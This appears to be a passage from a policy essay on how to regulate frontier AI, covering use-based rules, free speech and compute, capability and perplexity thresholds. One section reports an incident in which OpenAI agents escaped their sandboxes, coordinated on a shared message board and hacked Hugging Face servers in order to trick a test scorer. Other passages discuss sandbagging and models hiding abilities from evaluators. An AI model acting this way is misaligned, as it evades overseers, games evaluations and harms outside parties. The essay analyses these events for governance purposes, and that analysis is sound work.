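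But the ease of fine-tuning also weakens the case for regulating only deployment. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't recall the file. Use-based law then depends on finding the people who misuse the model, some of whom will be anonymous or abroad. Howard's objection applies mainly to laws that hold a developer responsible for other people's versions. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety rules and report incidents, which developers of open models can also do.

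### What use-based rules would look like

The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI into tiers with different rules. It bans a few outright, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit count as high-risk and carry duties to manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. Companies that run chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and most other uses carry no special duties. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal relied on these tiers. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations because such models did not fit neatly into any one tier.

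Howard supports the high-risk category and would also require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Some connections would need safety checks in advance. He would also secure the points where an attacker turns information into harm, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Existing law can cover some AI systems without mentioning them. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which protects patient data whether or not an algorithm handles it.

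Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. Reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. But they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and accept that defenses outside the model put a large burden on the rest of society. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as companies, on the ground that rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most distinctive risks.

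### The free-speech objection

In the United States, rules on building models may also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts laws that limit speech. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes one theory that a model's weights are speech because they resemble computer code, which is speech, and another that the model's outputs are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, goes further and argues that choosing training data, setting a model's goals and designing its guardrails are editorial decisions, like a publisher's. If courts agreed, many rules on training methods would be hard to defend against First Amendment challenges.

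The argument that code is speech goes back to the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the First Amendment protected his source code, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never settled the question. Two years later, another appeals court accepted that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts generally give the government more room to regulate what code does than to restrict the content of speech.

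In a similar ruling in February 2026, a third appeals court held that code can be protected speech but ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the organization had not shown that its code was expressive. That could be even harder to show for model weights. A separate article in Lawfare argues that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights only instruct a machine.

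In the next case, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI has appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, has filed a brief supporting California. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, still consider disclosure laws open to challenge.

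No court has ruled on a compute threshold, but it looks like one of the easier rules to defend against a free-speech challenge, since it counts arithmetic operations regardless of what a model expresses. The writers in Lawfare disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 but agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak". A rule on training data or on a model's political views would be much more vulnerable. Some use-based rules would be too, such as a ban on political deepfakes, because it restricts what people publish.

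### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of these arguments assume that a model can do harm only after it is finished and someone uses it. Howard wrote in 2023 that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". In July 2026, agents running on a model that OpenAI had never planned to release broke into another company's computers.

The trouble began during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June, with agents working in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). On May 12 an agent left a note where other agents could read it, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance.

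OpenAI then tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products to measure the models' full ability, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck set up a shared message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research, who took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They took control of some of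 Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack gained them nothing on the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check they were worried about.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 and that its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day. California later said in a complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

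The incident is strong evidence against Howard's 2023 claim, because a law that applied only to customers' use of finished products would not have covered any of it. Nobody had released the model, sold it or told it to attack Hugging Face. Training had also contributed to the behavior. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system during one run, and that the training had rewarded this.

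The break-in is much weaker evidence for regulating size. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Each model's share partly depends on how many copies were running, so the difference doesn't prove that either model was better behaved. Still, a size limit would have treated the two alike. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in. On that view, the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, whatever the model.

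### The developer as the user

A defender of use-based rules can answer that OpenAI itself was the user. Howard had allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that a company deploys a model during training if it connects the model to outside systems, and that the law should treat internal deployment like any other kind. This position is better than his earlier one, but it makes building harder to distinguish from using, because developers now train agents by having them act repeatedly in software environments. OpenAI's sandboxes were also meant to be isolated, so a rule triggered by an outside connection would have taken effect only after the isolation had failed. To prevent such a failure, the law would have to cover tests that are supposed to be sealed, and with them a good deal of training. Supporters of such a law could still reject any limit on size or architecture.

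Existing law may already make the developer liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, mostly requires intent, but one provision covers reckless damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that this provision could apply to running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a partial link to the internet. They cite Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction. But even this provision requires intentional access, and Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya thinks the 1990 law on computer misuse may not cover someone who recklessly lets such a system loose.

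Victims could also sue for negligence if they can show that the developer failed to guard against foreseeable harm. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*, would make these suits easier to win by treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. Whoever tested or used the model would pay for the damage however careful they had been, so a jury would not have to decide what counts as careful AI research. Porcaro concedes that courts have usually applied this rule only to physical injury and property damage, so it may not cover stolen data.

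In November 2026, California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

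The suit supports Perault's claim that existing laws apply to AI. But it challenges how OpenAI develops, trains and tests its models, and the state wants a judge to order changes. If the state wins, a court will set rules for part of how one company builds its models, after the harm has occurred.

Liability also has limits as a deterrent. It works through the money a company expects to lose, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. It depends, too, on someone tracing the harm to its source, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face several days in this case. Mandatory reporting would help, but the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress that month, would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording could exclude the setting in which this attack began.

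The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) opposes bans on whole categories of experiments and argues that governments and companies should get better at responding when an experiment escapes. It uses as an example the emergency response team that Carnegie Mellon University set up within weeks of the Morris worm. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005, and the foundation accepts that there is much less time now.

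## The case for training compute as a first filter

The main model behind the break-in at Hugging Face had no customers, so to prevent a similar incident, a government would have to monitor models while their developers were still training and testing them. No regulator could do this for every new model, and most are far too weak to need it. Supporters of compute thresholds propose starting with the models that took the most computation to train.

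Heim and Koessler make this argument at length, as do Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions. Neither group thinks compute can show that a model is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want every threshold to come with a way to update it.

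### A filter, then a test

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^25. Before training starts, the company notifies the regulator and tightens security around the computers that will hold the model's parameters. After training, testers check whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. If it can't, Heim and Koessler would let the company drop the extra precautions. If it can, the company's further duties depend on what the testers found, not on how much compute it used.

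Other regulators already work this way. The Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users doesn't directly measure how harmful a platform is, but it gives officials a simple way to decide where to look.

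Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or reproduce copyrighted text as easily as a large one, and a court hearing a negligence case has no reason to excuse a developer because its model took little compute to train. They would use compute only to look for models that might cause very large-scale harm.

### How compute compares with other measures

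The two papers list similar advantages for compute. The table compares it with four other measures that a law could use.

| | Training compute | Parameter count | Training cost | Number of users | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with capability and risk | Roughly | Less reliably | Roughly, until chip prices change | Shows reach more than ability | Most closely |
| Easy to count | Yes | Yes | Depends on the accounting | Fairly | No |
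| Known before training ends | Yes | Yes | Approximately | No | Only in part |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes, through cloud companies | Needs access to the model | Needs access to the accounts | Needs the company's records | Needs access and expertise |
| Hard to reduce without losing capability | Yes, for a given method | No | No, if cheaper chips are available | No | No |
| Exempts small developers | Yes, while compute is expensive | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Only after they have paid for the tests |

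The first row matters most, and it is also where the case for compute is easiest to criticize. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the average error in its predictions, and models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm because criminals can use them for more things and ordinary users rely on them more. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these connections is loose. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

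These weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk were each 0.8. If the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Differences in compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Compute would still help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but high compute alone would be a poor reason to ban one.

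Test scores avoid some of this problem because they measure capability directly, but they do worse on most of the other rows. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and researchers disagree about which tests to use. Heim and Koessler count three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. Testers also can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, because they may not have found the right way to bring it out. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test, and a model that behaves deceptively can do so itself. Researchers call this sandbagging.

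Parameter count is as easy to determine as compute but a worse guide to capability. A mixture of experts, such as DeepSeek-V3, can have many more parameters than a dense model of similar ability. Developers can also prune a finished model, deleting parameters that contribute little, without necessarily making it less capable.

A strong argument for compute is that developers work out how much they need before training starts, because training one of the largest models can take tens of thousands of chips. They can therefore protect a model against theft from the first day of training. The number of users is known only after release, when a thief may already have a copy. Heim and Koessler would still use user numbers as a second measure to pick out widely used models, whose failures would affect the most people.

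Compute is also the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check without learning a company's secrets. A cloud company can see how many of its chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. It is less clear how well this would work against a developer that wanted to hide a training run.

Developers can get around a compute threshold more easily than it first appears. With a fixed method, less compute produces a less capable model, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction matters for judging a company's motives, but the regulator misses a dangerous model either way. Developers can also avoid a threshold more deliberately through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, because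 some laws don't count the stronger model's compute.

One possible remedy is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that would once have needed 4 × 10^25, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler think companies can use this figure internally but advise regulators against using it. To calculate it, someone has to decide what counts as matching the older model, which raises the same difficulties as testing.

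### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

A compute threshold can cover models that turn out to be harmless and miss models that turn out to be dangerous. Lowering it reduces the misses but wastes more effort on harmless models. The right level depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and covering a harmless model is more serious when the law requires more of its developer.

Suppose a duty costs c for each model, and the probability that a particular model is dangerous is p. If the model is dangerous, the duty prevents a loss of L. The duty is then worth imposing when

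p × L > c

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, which is one of SB 53's criteria for a catastrophe. A duty to notify the government and run $100,000 worth of tests is then worth imposing on any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A duty to abandon a model worth $100 million is worth imposing only if the chance is more than 1 in 10. The costs are made up, but they show why someone can reasonably support a low threshold for testing and oppose a ban at the same level.

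Heim and Koessler reach a similar rule without the algebra. They want crude measures to trigger only light duties that the regulator can later lift, and stricter duties to come with higher thresholds. They make an exception for a few security precautions, because testing a model after someone has stolen it is too late. They would also use a threshold alone to decide when the largest cloud companies must check their customers' identities. A mistake there would do little harm, because the rule would cover only a handful of rich companies.

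Regulators could test every model to avoid missing dangerous ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that this would mean thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger. Startups would suffer most, because thorough testing is slow and expensive. That seems right when experts spend weeks testing each model. If automated tests became cheap and reliable, the case for leaving out smaller models would weaken.

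To catch more of the dangerous models, some drafts of SB 1047 also covered any model as capable as those above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but is willing to accept it. However, a small developer might then have to test its model to find out whether the law's testing requirement applies. The European approach avoids this problem by making officials responsible for finding the exceptions, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

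A general threshold could easily miss specialized biology models. Tools that predict the structure of proteins, for example, typically need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether President Biden's executive order was right to set a lower threshold for biological models. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and researchers know less about how the tools improve with scale. A threshold this low also may not narrow the field enough to be useful, because so many laboratories can afford the compute.

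### Whether the threshold should follow the leaders

In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that the most advanced models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold covered these models, while the American executive order covered only models trained with more compute. They wrote that a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would be "a very cautious approach" and the most likely to burden developers unnecessarily, but that it might become reasonable if society adapted too slowly to what models in that range could do.

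EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* now puts the training compute of the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the European threshold. That threshold once covered only the leading models, but because it hasn't changed, it now also covers models well behind them.

Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could instead set its threshold at, say, a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If that model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. The threshold would rise as the largest models grew, without new legislation, but a company couldn't tell whether the law applied to it without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. A regulator could solve this by publishing the threshold every few months.

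Whether the threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. Transformer's article recommends raising it slowly. The government would test models that use more compute than the previous generation and, if it found nothing dangerous, raise the threshold for the next generation. This is a sensible way to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears, which is the only problem the article addresses. It doesn't cover what to do later, when better methods bring the same ability to models that need less compute.

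That later stage has arrived for hacking. OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers, and other developers will in time need less compute to train models that could do the same. A government that wants to cover all of those models can't keep raising the threshold as the leaders advance, and may have to lower it. But better methods also let smaller companies build capable models, so a lower threshold would place duties on developers with less money to meet them. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a dilemma and that officials may have good reasons to move the threshold in either direction.

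Two American proposals of 2026, AB 1 and Anthropic's framework, would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. This is easier to defend as a way to identify models that might be dangerous than as a definition of the frontier. Critics who read it as the latter find it far too low. The defense holds only if models trained with 10^25 FLOP can have dangerous abilities.

### Whether a threshold protects startups

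Defenders present compute thresholds as a way to spare small developers. A company that can pay for a great deal of compute can presumably afford some safety tests. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10^25 about $7 million. They called their assumed rental price optimistic, and the estimates leave out salaries and everything before and after the main training run. University laboratories and new startups would rarely spend even these amounts on one model.

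David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks a threshold of 10^25 would do the opposite. In October 2026, after a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of the post. On November 30, according to EconoTimes, he argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller competitors.

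Sacks is right that computation is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1 million in 2030. A fixed threshold would then apply to many companies that officials didn't have in mind when they set it. They could raise the threshold to spare these companies, but they would be accepting more risk, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no less dangerous when chips are cheaper.

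He is also right that many compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, a developer would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an outside evaluator, run a security program and have experts try to break into its systems. If this cost $3 million a year, which is only a guess, it would equal 43 percent of the cost of a $7 million training run but 0.3 percent of a $1 billion research budget.

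Anthropic's framework deals with most of this through its second test, which is met by $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A startup that spent $7 million on a training run would normally be far below both figures. Cheaper chips would not change that, and the revenue figure would rise with inflation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the combined test would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

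Sacks was criticizing the draft bill, not the framework published in June. But *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the money test, Sacks's warning is mistaken about ordinary startups but would still apply to some larger companies. A fast-growing software company could earn $500 million from an AI product, train a fairly modest model of its own, and have the same duties as OpenAI. It could probably pay for the required testing, but it could reasonably ask why it needed it.

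The warning applies better to some other laws than to the one Sacks attacked. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum for revenue or spending, so its heavier duties can fall on a small company. AB 1 would limit its strongest duties to developers that spend heavily, but a small developer above the compute threshold would still have to assess its models for catastrophic risk. As chips get cheaper, these rules will reach smaller companies unless governments raise the thresholds.

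There is little hard evidence on how much these requirements would cost. EconoTimes reports no figure from Sacks, and Transformer's article gives none for its claim that compulsory testing of every model would be a "death knell" for many startups. Both arguments rest on the premise that small companies can't afford extensive testing. Transformer concludes that the law needs a threshold, while Sacks concludes that the bill's threshold is too low. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", which would require a rule for deciding which companies those are.

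Counts of the models above each threshold go out of date quickly. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates put a few others above that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The largest training runs now use about 10^27 operations, well above both thresholds, so neither threshold singles out frontier models, which was the purpose of the American one in 2023.

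### Suspicions about motive

Large companies have supported compute thresholds from the start, which makes some people suspicious. Pistillo and colleagues report that in May 2023 Microsoft suggested a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", and that OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. An established company may welcome a rule that costs it little but is expensive for its challengers. Economists call it regulatory capture when this leads a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

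Anthropic has faced the charge of self-interest for two different reasons. Sacks thinks its bill would favor rich laboratories by burdening their smaller competitors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the bill asks too little of Anthropic. He calls it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and says it reads as though the company put its business interests ahead of safety. Mowshowitz has a similar suspicion about the bill's requirement that the government go to court to block a dangerous model.

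Both charges could be true of a law that imposed expensive paperwork on everyone and few real limits on the leaders. The first is hard to sustain against Anthropic's framework, because its money test would exempt the small competitors that capture is supposed to hurt. The test doesn't answer Hashim, whose complaint is about what the covered companies would have to do, because a well-chosen threshold can't make up for weak duties.

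*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. But a compute threshold doesn't have to lead to an approval system. It can require only that a company send the government a notice and its test results, and the company can still be liable for any harm it causes. Compute could also matter even if governments relied on liability. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could treat a large training run as one sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm. A judge would then be using compute to assess a company's conduct after an accident, without a published threshold from which the company could have learned in advance what the law expected.

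## The case for thresholds based on capability or on the company

Training compute is easy to count, but even its defenders consider it a rough measure of danger. Some critics would instead test what a model can do and impose duties based on the results. Others would regulate any company that spends enough on AI research, regardless of which models it trains. But dangerous abilities are hard to test for, and a company that spends less than the threshold can still build a dangerous model.

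### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer or regulator picks a particular kind of harm, describes an ability that would make it much more likely, chooses a test for that ability, and decides in advance what must happen if a model has it. Several AI companies already set such thresholds for themselves in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model's ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

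To test for this, the developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 5 out of 50 people succeed without the model and 12 out of 50 succeed with it. The success rate is 24 percent with the model and 10 percent without it, but with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be anything from zero to about 28 percentage points. So the framework has to specify how large an increase is too large and what the developer must do when the result is unclear.

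Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company's tests didn't settle whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but they no longer ruled it out, so Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with the stronger protections as a precaution. These included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights.

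A law with the same structure would cover a cheap model that has the dangerous ability and exempt an expensive one that lacks it.

### A power to block releases

Anthropic's 2026 framework for federal legislation would still use compute and money to decide which developers the law covers, but test results could then stop a release. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the proposal, argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough. It says the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

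Under the framework, a developer would assess its own models and then give an independent evaluator access to its most capable ones and to unredacted risk reports. A government agency would review the paperwork. It could act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. Penalties could include fines and a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

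Anthropic offers several ways to keep officials from abusing this power. For example, the agency might have to ask a court to impose the penalties, and might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. The second restriction would make political favoritism harder, but it would also prevent the agency from blocking a model it thought was dangerous if the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed.

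The choice of evaluator therefore matters a lot, and Anthropic concedes that there is no mature field of independent evaluators yet. To stop companies from choosing a lenient one, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Even with good evaluators, a power over deployment comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face.

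### What tests can miss

Timing is a problem for any capability threshold, because nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model's abilities are hardest to judge then, even though some dangerous abilities are likely to emerge at that stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which academics wrote for Governor Newsom, adds as a matter of fairness that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after deployment that they applied. Duties that must begin before training, such as guarding the weights, therefore need a different threshold.

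Tests also miss some of a model's abilities. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them. One difficulty is that a model can do more with better software tools or more time to reason, so it could fall below a threshold in March and exceed it in June without any change to its parameters. Testers can supply tools and extra time themselves, and repeat the tests later, but they can't try everything that users will.

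Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if a bad test result brings expensive duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A law can remove most of this incentive by making tests compulsory. Lawmakers then need another way to decide who must run the tests, and compute or spending works better for this than capability.

A model may also hide an ability or behave unusually well when it recognizes a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This awareness affects low scores much more than high ones, because a model that completes a cyberattack in a test has shown that it can do so, while one that fails may be unable to do it or may not be trying. A law could reasonably impose duties after a high score but be slower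 to lift them after a low one.

Developers can manipulate test results too. They might test a model with its safety filters on, or remove specialist knowledge that a criminal could later restore by fine-tuning. Models also sometimes cheat, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's framework would ban misleading statements about tests and give outsiders access to the models. These measures should catch crude cheating by a company, but they offer less protection against a model that deceives both the company and the evaluator.

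### One score from many tests

Separate thresholds for biology, hacking and other risks need separate tests, and some people would prefer a single number. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organization Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical technique for placing people and test questions on a common scale. Here the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In its basic form, the expected score on a benchmark is

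score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. Statisticians estimate these values together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy.

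*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for o3, a later OpenAI model. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 138 and, for illustration, a steepness of 0.1, that gap would mean a score of about 25 percent for GPT-4o and about 75 percent for o3.

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in tests of Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. *Epoch AI*, another page from the same notes, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, so a law would have to specify whose version counts. Rival companies would find it harder to train for secret benchmarks, but they would have good reason to object if Anthropic's private tests determined their legal duties.

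A general index also hides specialized skills. A biology model might be excellent at redesigning viruses and poor at everything else, which would give it a low overall score. The index is more useful for finding broadly capable models, which a regulator could then test for particular dangers.

### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure that doesn't use tasks at all. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. For a passage of N tokens, the formula is

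perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The exponential of 1.39 is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

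The average before the last step, 1.39 in this example, is the log-perplexity, which is also the loss that developers reduce during pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most AI techniques, though they look varied, are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

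overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and on that text the log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated.

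Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a legal measure, because two models that predict text equally well get the same score even if one took much less compute to train. Developers can also measure perplexity at the end of pre-training, before they teach the model to act as an agent. Most capability tests come later, when the model has had more training that might lead it to hide its abilities.

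Comparing companies is harder, because they split text into tokens differently. The model in the earlier example gave the three-token passage a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. If another company's model gave the same passage the same probability but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on perplexity per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Regulators could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token, and by testing every model on the same text.

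### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a monitoring method to succeed reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

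On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, broadened this into a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building smarter models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew and people's own abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

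Such a limit would be a cap, but companies could raise it once they met the conditions. So far, it is only a proposal for an agreement among companies. A government could write the same measure into law, either as a limit or as a trigger for testing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 paper behind the compute formula, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit.

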